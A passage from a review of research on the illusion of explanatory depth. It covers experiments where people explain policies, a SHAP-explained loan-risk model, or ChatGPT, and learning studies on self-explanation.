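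Self-rated understanding fell by 0.24 points among people who explained and did not change reliably among those who listed reasons. The link between difference and prejudice was almost the same in both groups. With both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, political moderates who had explained were 0.23 more prejudiced against the groups most unlike them than against those most like them, compared with 0.26 for moderates who had listed reasons. Among people with extreme politics, the figures were 0.40 for those who had explained and 0.41 for those who had listed reasons. The first experiment, with 296 people, had suggested that explaining helps moderates, but the main experiment did not confirm this. Voelkel and colleagues calculate that the main experiment would very probably have detected a medium-sized effect, so any real effect is likely to be small.

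More people dropped out when they had to explain (41%) than when they had to list reasons (25%). Voelkel and colleagues note similar differences in the 2013 experiments. As in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, this uneven dropout could make explaining look more effective than it is. That is a bigger problem for the 2013 experiments, which found an effect on attitudes, than for this one, which found none.

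In an MIT master's thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, Humiston (2023) tested whether people who have just lost confidence in their understanding are easier to persuade. Humiston confirmed, with a much larger sample than in earlier studies, that people rate their understanding of a policy lower after explaining it. In another experiment, some people explained a policy before reading a persuasive argument about it and others did not. Those who had explained the policy changed their positions less. People who doubt their grasp of a policy may also doubt their ability to judge an argument about it, and so keep their existing views.

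The result suggests that failing to explain a model may not make a user more willing to listen to corrections. The lender might realise that she doesn't know how the model treats dependents and still pay little attention to a warning that it makes mistakes about large families.

### When keeping an opinion is reasonable

Levy argues that moderation, which researchers in this area usually treat as an improvement, is often a mistake. Few people know enough medicine to explain how a vaccine works, and even those who do would also have to know about its production, delivery and cost to judge a vaccination policy for themselves. Most people who support such a policy are justified because they rely on experts. Finding out that they can't explain the mechanism doesn't weaken that justification, so they are worse off if it makes them less confident in the policy.

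Levy accepts that experts are unreliable on some questions, and that people who lose confidence in poor advice may benefit. But people can't tell from failing to explain something whether the advice they have been following is good or poor.

Similarly, the lender's best reason for following the loan model is its 83% accuracy, which doesn't depend on how well she can explain it. If she had been following it because she thought she understood its reasoning, she should now rely on its accuracy instead. That might not change any of her decisions.

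Researchers therefore have to measure ratings of understanding, opinions and behaviour separately, because people can lower their ratings and learn something about themselves without changing their opinions or behaviour. Intentions, such as students' plans to keep using ChatGPT, are closer to behaviour than ratings of understanding are, but people don't always do what they intend. For the lender, a useful experiment would record which loans she funds when the model is right and when it is wrong. It would compare her with people who list reasons for their decisions and people who write nothing, and count how many quit in each group.

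## An experiment in which users explained a loan-risk model

Chromik and colleagues ran what is probably still the most direct test of whether explaining an AI model lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it. They ran the experiment twice. Ratings fell clearly after 40 supervised participants explained the model in writing. Among 107 unsupervised participants, ratings barely changed until people saw how poorly they had predicted the model's scores. Nobody was asked to fund a loan, so the experiment didn't test whether explaining a model improves decisions.

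### How a correct sum can mislead

The model uses seven facts about each loan request, such as the borrower's credit record and number of dependents. To keep the task manageable, Chromik and colleagues chose only facts that come in categories. Five of them have two possible values, one has three and one has four, so the model can distinguish at most 384 kinds of borrower. It is still hard to understand because it is a *random forest* of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the facts. A person can follow the branches of one tree but can't keep track of what all 100 do together.

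The numbers behind the red and blue cells are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among players who may have helped one another. Here they divide the difference between a borrower's score and the 32% baseline among the seven facts. The software, SHAP, estimates how much the score changes when it takes a given fact into account, repeats this for different combinations of the other facts, and averages the results. The 7 points that one borrower lost for having three or more dependents are an average of this kind.

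The baseline and the contributions always add up to the model's score, but the contributions can mislead people about what would happen if one fact were different. For example, an invented model might use only two facts, whether borrowers are self-employed and whether they live in the country. It gives self-employed borrowers who live in the country a score of 62% and everyone else 22%. If all four kinds of borrower are equally common, the average score is 32% and the Shapley values are as follows.

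| Borrower | Contribution of job | Contribution of area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, country | +15 | +15 | 62% |
| Self-employed, town | +5 | −15 | 22% |
| Employee, country | −15 | +5 | 22% |
| Employee, town | −5 | −5 | 22% |

A lender who looks at the self-employed borrower in town sees that self-employment added 5 points. She may conclude that the same borrower would score lower as an employee, but the score would still be 22%. No single row shows the model's actual rule, that only the combination is risky, though she could work it out by comparing all four rows. With seven facts there are far more combinations to compare, and the site shows her 16 requests at a time.

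Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, question whether people can rely on such sums when a model's inputs interact, and propose a way to detect interactions behind a single prediction. An explanation could instead show a separate contribution for every combination of facts, but seven facts would require 127 numbers per borrower. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, suggest, as a compromise, grouping only the inputs that interact strongly. In the invented example, the table would then have one entry for job and area together, showing the lender +30 for the self-employed borrower in the country and −10 for everyone else.

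Chromik and colleagues expected their table to create an illusion of understanding in two ways. People might generalize from a few rows to rules that fail for other borrowers. They might also feel that they understood the model because they knew which facts it uses and had seen some of their effects. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) offers some support for this. It found that people's confidence was in line with their accuracy on points that an explanation stated outright, but that they were overconfident about points it left out, especially when the explanation showed how important each input was. Chromik and colleagues' table leaves out how the facts combine. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) adds that users can misread the explanation itself when it omits something they need to interpret it, which is a separate problem from misunderstanding the model.

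### Five stages

The unsupervised participants began with a table of requests and scores, without colours or contributions. They had five minutes to work out how the model made its predictions, and then rated their understanding. The supervised participants skipped this stage.

Everyone then had up to ten minutes with the coloured table. They could sort it, draw a new sample of 16 requests, or make up a borrower and see the model's score. The model had got half of the requests in each sample wrong, although it is right about 83% of the time, so people may have seen more odd cases than they would on a real lending site. They then rated themselves a second time, wrote their 50 to 100 words about the model, guided by three questions, and rated themselves again.

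People then answered the eight prediction questions and gave another rating before they knew how they had done. Finally, they saw their results with the coloured contributions for each request. This last stage replaces the expert's explanation in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. The table shows the average ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Time of rating | Supervised (40 people) | Unsupervised (107 people) |
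|---|---|---|
| After seeing scores without explanations | no such stage | 4.33 |
| After exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing only scores, unsupervised participants already rated themselves above 4 on average, where 4 means knowing which facts matter more than others. The coloured table raised that average by 0.42, and 53 of the 107 participants raised their rating by at least a point.

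After the writing task, the supervised group's average rating fell by 0.65, and 48% of the group lowered their rating. Ratings of household devices fell by about as much in Wilson's second experiment. In the unsupervised group, 25% lowered their rating and the average fell by only 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Meyers and colleagues found similarly small drops in people who had only copied out a text.

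The average drop was small partly because some participants raised their ratings while others lowered them. The 27 unsupervised participants who lowered their ratings must have done so by at least 27 points in total, but the group's total fell by only about 15. Others must therefore have raised their ratings after writing, by about 12 points or more in total. Perhaps writing helped them piece together what they had seen, or perhaps producing an answer made them feel that they knew it.

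Taking the prediction test barely changed users' ratings of their own understanding in either group, and the supervised group's average rose slightly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* therefore overstates these results when it reports that making users apply their understanding in practice "consistently" lowers their ratings of it. Ratings fell only after users found out how many of their answers were wrong. At that point 45% of the supervised group and 67% of the unsupervised group lowered their ratings, and both falls were significant.

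### What people did with the table

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they worked. They looked for patterns in the colours and then for cells that broke the pattern. One decided early that credit history predicted the score regardless of the other facts, then found an exception after drawing a few more samples. Another noticed one unusually strong effect, realised that the facts must interact, and began to investigate. Participants often copied a borrower into the tool for made-up requests and changed one fact at a time, which is a good way to find interactions.

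All six realised that the facts interact, but they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. They made up short rules to remember what they had found. One such rule, "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", left out the borrower's gender, which also affected the predicted risk. Some assumed that risk must either rise or fall steadily with the number of dependents, and called the model illogical when it did neither.

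During the writing task, some participants drew on these rules and on the colours they remembered. This may be one reason why writing doesn't always lower people's confidence. A participant who has three or four such rules can write 100 words, and the task would not show her that a rule fails for other borrowers. Wilson's students also lowered their ratings less when their explanations felt complete, whether or not the explanations were complete.

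### Writing compared with test results

Only the supervised group lost much confidence after writing, but the two groups finished with almost the same ratings, 3.73 and 3.64. If writing had revealed gaps that the test results didn't, we might expect the supervised group to have finished clearly lower. Instead, the two stages seem to have partly revealed the same gaps, so people who had already lowered their ratings after writing lowered them less after seeing the results.

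The design can't confirm this, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and nobody skipped the writing. Writing down their beliefs may have made people take their wrong predictions more seriously, or the results might have lowered ratings just as much without the writing. A group that went straight from the table to the test would have helped separate these possibilities, as would a group that rated itself repeatedly without doing either task. The last stage also combined a score with new explanations for eight requests, so people may have been reacting to their low scores or to contributions they hadn't expected.

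Scores were low. After exploring the model and explaining it, the supervised group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the unsupervised group 2.66, about one more than the 1.86 expected from random guessing. People did a little better when near misses count. Averaged over all questions, predictions were off by 1.07 ranges in the supervised group and 1.22 in the unsupervised group, compared with 1.7 for random guessing. Nobody took a test before the writing task, so it isn't clear whether writing improved people's predictions.

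It is also hard to say whether the final ratings were more accurate than the earlier ones, because passing the test takes more understanding than a rating in the middle of the scale implies. Someone who knows that a bad credit record matters most, and roughly how the other facts rank, deserves a 4. To place a borrower's score within a range of 20 points, she would also need to know how much each fact counts and how the facts combine, which is the level of understanding that a 7 represents. She could fail most of the test and still be right to rate herself 4. Both groups' final ratings averaged below 4.

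After seeing their results, some participants seem to have judged their own understanding too harshly. Supervised participants who got four questions right didn't lower their ratings on average, but unsupervised participants lowered theirs even with five right, nearly three times what guessing would give. Few people can have scored that high, so this finding is based on a handful of cases. Chromik and colleagues suggest that unsupervised participants had expected to do better.

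People may also have changed their idea of what good understanding is, as participants in *Better Together?* said they had. Chromik and colleagues tried to prevent this by defining levels 1, 4 and 7 of the scale at the start. Still, participants who have just learned that understanding the model well means being able to predict its scores may rate themselves more strictly afterwards.

Most participants agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding (85% in the supervised group and 69% in the unsupervised group). The question was about the procedure as a whole, so these figures can't show whether people valued the writing or the feedback.

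### Does explaining work only when people make an effort?

Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model gives people a more realistic view of their understanding only if they are willing to put in the mental effort. They had expected supervised participants to think slowly and carefully and unsupervised ones to rely on quick impressions, and the times were consistent with this. On average, supervised participants spent longer doing the writing task (10.9 minutes against 6.7), exploring the coloured table (9.8 against 3.8) and answering the prediction questions (7.1 against 3.3). Unsupervised participants were more confident in their predictions, even though these were further off.

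The difference between the groups is probably real, because a gap as wide as 48% against 25% would be unlikely with this many people if writing had the same effect in both. But the groups differed in more than effort. The supervised participants came from a university mailing list and were mostly under 25. The others came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and all had at least an undergraduate degree.

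The supervision itself might explain the result. A moderator watched the supervised participants over a video call, and these participants could ask questions during the introduction. Someone who has just struggled to write a paragraph while being watched may give a lower rating to avoid seeming boastful. Nobody watched the unsupervised participants. They had also given one more rating before they began to write, and people who have already rated themselves twice may prefer to keep their ratings consistent.

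Another possibility is that the effort participants made before writing was what mattered. The supervised participants spent six more minutes at the table, so they had more chances to find exceptions, and people who have seen many exceptions find it harder to write a general rule. If so, asking people to explain a model after a quick look at it would do little, however hard they tried to write a good explanation.

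Chromik and colleagues recorded how long each person spent on each task, but the paper gives only group averages, so readers can't check whether people who spent longer writing lowered their ratings more than others in the same group. Even that comparison would be uncertain, because people may write slowly when they already have doubts. It would be better to assign people at random to work with or without a moderator, or to pay half of them extra for explanations that match the model's behaviour. Until someone does this, effort is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two groups, but supervision and the time people spent are about as plausible.

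### Related experiments

A direct replication is hard to find. Other researchers have tested parts of the result, mostly without a writing task.

In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik tried to make interactions easier to see. The study used the same loan records and a similar model, also built from 100 trees. Plots next to the coloured table showed how much each fact's contribution varied between borrowers. A wide plot is a sign that the fact's effect depends on something else. Warning icons marked unusual contributions, and short texts explained the numbers.

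Sixteen people with graduate degrees explored this display for 10 to 15 minutes and rated their understanding at 4.07 on average. They then predicted the model's scores for six requests, with the plots still available. Six of the 16 did worse than random guessing. Of the 11 who had rated themselves 4 or higher, only six did better than random guessing. One participant said there were probably too many "intersecting correlations" for someone who isn't good with numbers. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that showing people where interactions occur doesn't by itself stop them from overrating their understanding.

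Several experiments have found that people's self-ratings change less than their ability to predict a model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often explanations were correct. When all were correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40% when 70% of explanations were correct, and to 37% when 55% were. People's ability to predict the AI's decisions fell more steeply. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), participants predicted the output of a system that judges whether sentences are positive or negative. Their predictions got worse as the researchers added noise, but the system felt just as predictable to them. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. People can judge the mood of a sentence themselves, so they may feel that they know how the system judges it.

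The lender has the same problem, since she has her own ideas about who repays loans. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling a model's inputs with letters. For half an hour, 64 students explored a random forest through *counterfactual explanations*, which show small changes to a case that would reverse the model's decision. Some students could choose which inputs the explanations were allowed to change, the software chose these settings at random for others, and the rest had no settings. The three groups did about equally well on a test of the model, but those with no settings rated their understanding highest. So people's ratings of their understanding can differ between displays when their tested understanding doesn't, even if they have no everyday beliefs about the inputs.

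The experiment closest to the writing task is about a medical robot. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) asked 130 people in China to imagine that they needed an infusion after eating spoiled food. Half read that pharmacists would prepare it, and half read that AI robots would. Participants rated how well they understood the preparation, described it in as much detail as they could, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.65 to 4.51 for pharmacists but hardly changed for robots, going from 3.30 to 3.27.

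Gong and colleagues conclude that people have an illusion of understanding humans but recognize that they find AI hard to understand. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, likewise found that people overrate their understanding of how doctors make decisions and regard algorithms as black boxes. On this view, asking people to explain an AI system would do little for those who already find it mysterious. The participants who imagined the robots had seen no explanation of how the robots work, and their initial ratings of their understanding were lower than the final ratings in either loan group.

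However, another experiment by Gong and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. People who read about the robots rated their understanding at 4.41, more than a point higher, and then answered three factual questions about how the robots prepare medication. Each question had three options, so guessing would have produced one correct answer on average, and they averaged 0.95. They may well have overrated their understanding of the AI, but they weren't asked to explain it.

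In a further experiment, Gong and colleagues gave some people a consent form that described how the robots prepare infusions. Those who read it rated their understanding at 5.19, compared with 3.72 for those who didn't. Like the coloured table, the form made people feel they understood the system better. The researchers didn't then ask readers to explain the process and rate their understanding again, so we don't know how much of that feeling would have remained after they tried to explain it.

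## Experiments in which users explained a chatbot, or what it told them

In spring 2023, Elsayed and Verheyen asked students to explain how ChatGPT works. Afterwards, the students rated their understanding of it lower, but they were just as willing as before to hand in its text as their own work. This seems to have been the first test for the illusion of explanatory depth with a chatbot, and direct follow-ups are hard to find. In a more recent experiment, students explained what a chatbot had told them about everyday things.

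### A causal chain for ChatGPT

Elsayed and Verheyen recruited students online and on university campuses about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They excluded computer science students so that all participants would be laypeople. The final sample was 170 unpaid volunteers, mostly university students and mostly of Arab descent, with an average age of 21.

After training on the seven-point scale with Rozenblit and Keil's materials, the students on average rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works at 4.17, their likelihood of submitting ready-made text from it in an assignment at 2.90, and the moral acceptability of using such text at 3.18.

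Next, 80 of the students explained how ChatGPT produces its responses. As in the 2002 experiments, the prompt asked for an unbroken causal chain, but it also told students to consider how ChatGPT selects and verifies information. Elsayed and Verheyen hoped that this would make students see why they shouldn't trust the text blindly. But the wording could also suggest to students that ChatGPT does verify information.

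The other 90 students read a warning based on a real message to master's students at Erasmus University Rotterdam. They learned that handing in AI-generated text can be fraud, that its sources may be unreliable or may not exist, and that plagiarism detectors would probably catch it. Both groups then gave the three ratings again.

Self-rated understanding fell among the students who explained and rose among those who read the warning. The difference between these changes was far larger than chance would normally produce (F(1,168) = 22.04, where chance alone gives values around 1). The paper reports an effect size of .013, but the F value implies about .12, which means the task accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much ratings changed.

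Part of that difference comes from the rise in the warning group, although the fall among the explainers was also significant on its own. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that students may have felt they were supposed to understand ChatGPT better after reading about it, or that they interpreted "understanding" loosely. Students may also have learned something from the warning, since it is useful to know that ChatGPT can invent sources, even if that doesn't explain how it works. As in several experiments on devices, no group rated itself twice without a task in between, so re-rating alone may have caused part of the fall.

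In an earlier experiment, people who explained a medical algorithm lost less confidence in their understanding than the students did. Cadario (2020) asked people to describe the steps by which a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer. Average ratings fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Cadario and colleagues say people see algorithms as black boxes, which would explain the smaller drop, but the students' ratings of ChatGPT started only slightly higher and fell further. This may be because the students were familiar with ChatGPT from using it, or because their prompt was stricter.

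### Why the students' plans didn't change

On average, neither group became more or less likely to submit ChatGPT's text or changed its view of whether doing so is acceptable. Most of the policy experiments also found that understanding changed but opinions did not.

Elsayed and Verheyen expected likelihood of use to fall along with understanding, and the two were correlated at the start (.40). Given the spread of answers, a student who rated her understanding one point higher than a classmate would typically have rated her likelihood of submitting the text about half a point higher. If understanding drives use, a one-point fall in understanding should have lowered that likelihood by about half a point. Among the students who explained, the estimate was 0.01 of a point, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way.

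Single ratings are noisy, which makes links between changes look weaker than they are, so this estimate may be too low. But the original correlation could also have arisen because using ChatGPT a lot makes students feel that they understand it. If so, a student who loses that feeling has no particular reason to change her habits.

Raising people's understanding may affect use more than lowering it does. In two other experiments by Cadario, people who saw a simple picture of how the skin cancer algorithm works rated their understanding about 1.5 points higher than people who didn't, and their willingness to use the algorithm 0.7 to 0.8 points higher. One of the pictures showed the algorithm comparing a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, which both explains the algorithm and gives people a reason to trust it. A student who fails to explain ChatGPT gets no comparable information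 about how good it is.

The null result is also weak evidence because the students' answers left little room for change. The average was 2.90 on a scale that starts at 1, so many students had probably already said they were unlikely to submit ChatGPT's text. Even a warning written to discourage submitting it didn't lower the average. Some students may have already received a similar warning from their university, since universities were starting to send them at the time.

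Students who were initially more willing to submit the text lowered their ratings more. Elsayed and Verheyen therefore recommend testing people who already use chatbots this way or are considering it. That would be a better test, but regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that the test would succeed.

The sample may have been unusually honest or hard-working. Elsayed and Verheyen point out that people who avoid unnecessary work, and might use ChatGPT to do so, are less likely to volunteer for an unpaid survey. They also excluded people who wrote non-answers such as "It does everything". This rule could remove careless students only from the group that had to write, so the two groups may have differed in more than their task.

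In the warning group, students who came to see the practice as less acceptable also became less likely to do it. A one-point change in acceptability went with a change of 0.82 in likelihood. Elsayed and Verheyen advise universities to appeal to students' values. However, the warning mentioned fraud and didn't make the practice less acceptable to students on average, so it is unclear what kind of appeal would work.

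The main limitation for judging explanation prompts is that the question was about cheating. A student who knows that ChatGPT invents sources may still submit its text because she doubts that anyone will check, while another who believes everything it writes may refuse on principle. Elsayed and Verheyen didn't ask students to judge any of ChatGPT's answers, so we don't know whether explaining the chatbot would have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

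### Describing use instead of mechanism

About 36% of the 80 explanations described how to use ChatGPT or what it can do. One student wrote, "I ask it questions and it answers me." These students had seen examples of good explanations in the training and had read a prompt asking for an unbroken causal chain. Yılmaz found that a similar share of people gave no mechanism when explaining policies.

These students in effect described a procedure, like someone who is asked how a car's engine works and explains how to drive. People rarely overrate their knowledge of familiar procedures, so these students had little reason to lower their ratings.

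If this is right, most of the fall in understanding should have come from the other 51 or so students. Elsayed and Verheyen don't report the two sets of ratings separately, but they suspect that shallow answers kept the task from affecting students' plans. Comparing the two sets would be easy and would help designers decide whether a product should ask again when a user describes only how she uses the model.

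Students who try to describe how a chatbot works often get it wrong. For *Using large language models to support pre-service teachers mathematical reasoning*, researchers asked 129 trainee teachers at the University of Siegen in Germany in December 2023 how they thought ChatGPT works. The table shows the most common ideas. One answer could contain several ideas, and the researchers counted an idea only when two raters agreed it was there.

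| Idea in the student's answer | Students |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uses data from the internet | 66 |
| It works like a search engine | 33 |
| It processes or filters data | 30 |
| It learns from its conversations with users | 19 |
| It takes information from a database | 18 |
| The student doesn't know how some or all of it works | 18 |
| It uses algorithms | 12 |
| It is a trained model | 11 |

The search engine answer is wrong about how a language model produces text, although many chatbots can now also search the web. It is still a complete story, in which ChatGPT receives a question, looks up the answer and summarises what it finds, so a student can write it down without noticing that anything is missing. The researchers didn't ask students to rate their understanding, so it's not clear how confident these students were.

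A mistaken idea of how a chatbot works may affect how people use it. One student who compared ChatGPT to Google typed the word "Proof" followed by a theorem, as she might in a search box, and asked nothing further. Another discussed with ChatGPT which theorems he would need before starting. But he used ChatGPT regularly while she was new to it, and his explanation, that it draws on databases, was also inadequate. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show that people who explain ChatGPT better also use it better.

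A looser prompt makes it even easier for people to avoid explaining the mechanism. *Gaining insight through explaining?* describes an experiment in which 155 German speakers read a news article about an AI system that helps predict severe weather by searching satellite images for comma-shaped clouds. Then 79 of them explained in writing to an imaginary acquaintance how AI supports such predictions, while the other 76 wrote nothing. The instructions asked for detail but did not ask for a chain of causes, and nobody received training or an example.

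*Gaining insight through explaining?* (2021) reports that both groups rated their own knowledge higher than they had before reading, and that those who explained rated it no lower than those who only read. Most explanations were short summaries of the article. The researchers classed 62 of the 79 as causally simple, and only eight mentioned any uncertainty, although the article had stated that the system recognised the clouds with 99% accuracy but predicted severe weather with only 64%. People who wrote longer explanations were more confident that they had explained the topic well.

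This experiment differs from Elsayed and Verheyen's in more than the wording of the prompt. People had just read an article they could summarise, and the researchers had excluded anyone who rated their knowledge at 5 or higher at the start, which may have removed some of the people with the most inflated views. Researchers would need to give both kinds of prompt to users of the same AI system to find out how much the wording matters.

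### After a lesson on language models

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent experiment and lists nine things that a layperson should understand about language models. The list could be used to mark explanations of ChatGPT. One item is that a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Another is that producing a statement is different from retrieving it, which the trainee teachers who described a search engine had missed.

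Lincroft and colleagues gave 61 people with no formal background in AI one of two interactive tools to learn from. Thirty-two used PatchLens, which shows a model's intermediate predictions of the next word and lets people copy part of its internal state from one sentence to another. For example, a model would normally complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but if a user drags in part of the model's state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it outputs "Paris". The other 29 used Transformer Explainer, which shows the parts of a smaller model and how data flows through them.

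Afterwards, everyone took a test of 13 multiple-choice questions and then rated how much they agreed with nine statements beginning "I could explain", one for each topic. The PatchLens group's agreement averaged 3.45 out of 5 and the other group's 3.30. On the test, the PatchLens group answered 57% correctly and the other group 67%, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

People who rated themselves higher overall tended to do better on the test. But 15 of the 61 gave themselves the same rating for all nine topics. Among the rest, Lincroft and colleagues found no clear sign that people rated themselves higher on the topics they had answered correctly. Six of the topics had only one test question each, so a real link would have been hard to detect.

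If people can't tell which parts of a lesson they have understood, asking them to explain it might help by making them go through the parts one by one. Nobody in this experiment had to write an explanation, so it doesn't test that idea. The next step would be to have people write one after the lesson, mark it against the nine topics, and see whether they lower their ratings only for the topics they left out or got wrong.

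### Explaining what the chatbot said

People also use chatbots to learn about other subjects, which may lead them to overestimate how well they could explain those subjects. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) gives more detail on the 102-student experiment in *Overconfidence without Understanding*. The researchers used four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, and had ChatGPT write a detailed explanation for each in advance.

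One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions, and it returned the prepared texts. A second group read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third received nothing. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

Ratings fell most among the students who had used the chatbot, by 0.54 of a point more than among those who had only read the texts and 0.90 more than among those who had received nothing. The first difference matters more because both groups had the same information. With only about 34 students per group, the evidence for it is moderate (p = .030).

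*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports that the chatbot group also wrote less accurate explanations than the reading group, judging by coders' ratings and by measures of the text such as its length and variety of words. So the students who used the chatbot may have had good reason to give their own explanations low marks, after mistakenly predicting that they would do better.

Aslanov and Felmer conclude that interacting with ChatGPT makes the illusion larger. But unlike students in the reading group, those in the chatbot group asked the questions themselves and knew that the answers came from ChatGPT. Asking may have made them feel more involved in finding the answers than they were, or they may have read less carefully because they expected to be able to ask again. Adding a group that read the texts with ChatGPT named as the source would help separate these explanations.

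The experiment concerns what the chatbot told students, not how the chatbot works. The students also did not explain the answers back to the chatbot for correction, as learners do with some AI tutors.

The two kinds of explanation would overlap if the lending website let the lender ask a chatbot about the loan model before she had to explain it herself, because the chatbot would be telling her how an AI model works. If the zipper result applies here, she would expect to explain the model well but write a poorer explanation than if she had read the same text on a help page. Writing it would show her that she had been overconfident, but she might have understood more if she had never used the chatbot.

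## Studies of learning: when explaining back builds understanding

Learning researchers usually ask students to explain things to help them learn, regardless of the effect on their confidence. Dozens of experiments with textbooks and maths problems have supported this use, and a few recent ones have tested it with chatbots and AI-written code. In all of them, people explained subject matter or code, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether explaining a model's reasoning would help users understand the model.

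### How explaining teaches

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 14 American eighth-graders a textbook passage on how blood circulates. The students read its 101 sentences one at a time and said after each one what it meant. An experimenter asked them to clarify vague answers and, at 22 points, to say what a particular part of the circulatory system is for. Ten other students read the passage twice and were not asked to explain it.

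Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and by 22 among those who reread. Half of the questions went beyond what the passage stated, such as why a hole between the two sides of the heart would make oxygen delivery less efficient. On these questions, the students who explained gained 22.6 points and those who reread gained 12.5.

Chi and colleagues also used the students' drawings and definitions to work out how each of them pictured the system. Half of the students began with a single loop, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. In reality, blood passes through the heart twice on each round, once on its way to the lungs and once on its way to the rest of the body. Eight of the 14 students who explained ended up with an accurate picture of this double loop, compared with two of nine who reread. (The tenth already had it before reading.)

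Explaining seems to have helped partly because it made students fill gaps in the text. The passage described the septum, a wall that divides the heart, but didn't say why the heart needs one. One student worked out that it stops the blood on the two sides from mixing. Students also linked the steps to one another. About 41% of their inferences combined a sentence with an earlier one, and about 30% combined a sentence with something the student already knew.

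Explaining can also help people correct a wrong mental model, their picture of how something works. Another student believed at first that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart, he said that it must pass through the heart again before going anywhere else, and his mental model changed. About a quarter of the explanations were wrong, but this didn't seem to hold students back. Chi and colleagues suggest that once a student has said something wrong, later sentences in the text can contradict it and prompt a correction. This requires the later sentences to be right, which is safer to assume of a textbook than of a chatbot.

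Chi and colleagues also think that explanations work best in small pieces. They describe a child who had read about blood clotting and could say that platelets form a scab over a cut. When he had to answer again with his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Both accounts were complete stories, and he could hold one without giving up the other. The researchers therefore recommend asking learners for partial explanations as they go along, though they say complete explanations may be better for assessing what people understand.

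Participants in experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth are asked for a complete explanation, with an unbroken causal chain. This may work well for exposing overconfidence but poorly for teaching. To help the lender learn how the loan model works, the lending website might do better to ask about each new row, such as why this borrower scored higher than the previous one, than to ask for a single paragraph at the end.

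The experiment has three weaknesses. Students who explained the passage spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on it, while those who reread it spent 1 hour and 6 minutes. The 22 questions about what a part is for may also have prepared students for the harder test questions, many of which required that knowledge. And the students didn't rate their own understanding, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who learned more also judged themselves more accurately.

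### Explaining compared with being told

Many larger experiments have since found similar benefits. The thesis *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners in total, which Bisra and four co-authors first published in 2018. Learners who had to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average than those who didn't. The average learner who explained would therefore have outscored about 71% of those who didn't.

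The benefit was smaller when the other group did something useful instead. It was 0.67 standard deviations compared with no additional explanation, 0.35 compared with reading a ready-made explanation, and 0.30 compared with using another study technique. The second figure is the most relevant to chatbots, which can explain almost anything on request. It suggests that producing an explanation helps learners beyond giving them the information it contains. But this figure comes from only six comparisons, and Bisra describes one experiment in which learners who received explanations were better at drawing inferences than those who produced their own.

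Some of the benefit may also come from spending more time on the material. When McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave a comparison group extra maths problems to fill the time that explaining took, the two groups learned about equally well, according to Bisra. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests taken straight after the lesson, but much less evidence that explaining helps in ordinary classrooms or that people still remember more after a delay. Prompts to explain can also improve one kind of learning at the expense of another, as *Eliciting explanations* (2016) points out.

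The type of prompt matters as well. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the meta-analysis's results by type of prompt. Prompts to explain had an average effect of 0.68, and prompts to justify had an average effect of 0.42. Metacognitive prompts, which ask learners to compare what they understand with what they should understand, had an effect of only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. These prompts come closest to asking people to check their own confidence. Perhaps people learn less from checking their understanding than from explaining, but only three studies used metacognitive prompts.

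In an online experiment with 126 people, Bisra also tested how specific a prompt should be. Some readers received general prompts to explain a text, others received prompts that mentioned its content, and the rest received none. Those with general prompts did best on short-answer questions, although all three groups recalled about the same amount of the text. General prompts may have helped because they let readers explain whatever they found unclear. But they also make it easier to avoid the hard part, as many of Elsayed and Verheyen's students did. Asking the lender how the loan model treats dependents would give her less room to do this, but it would help her only if that was what she had misunderstood.

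People who explain things to themselves may also become better judges of what they know. *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1992) reports that students who explain worked examples to themselves learn better and assess their own understanding more accurately. But students who explain without being asked may simply be better students, so the link doesn't show that explaining made their self-assessments more accurate.

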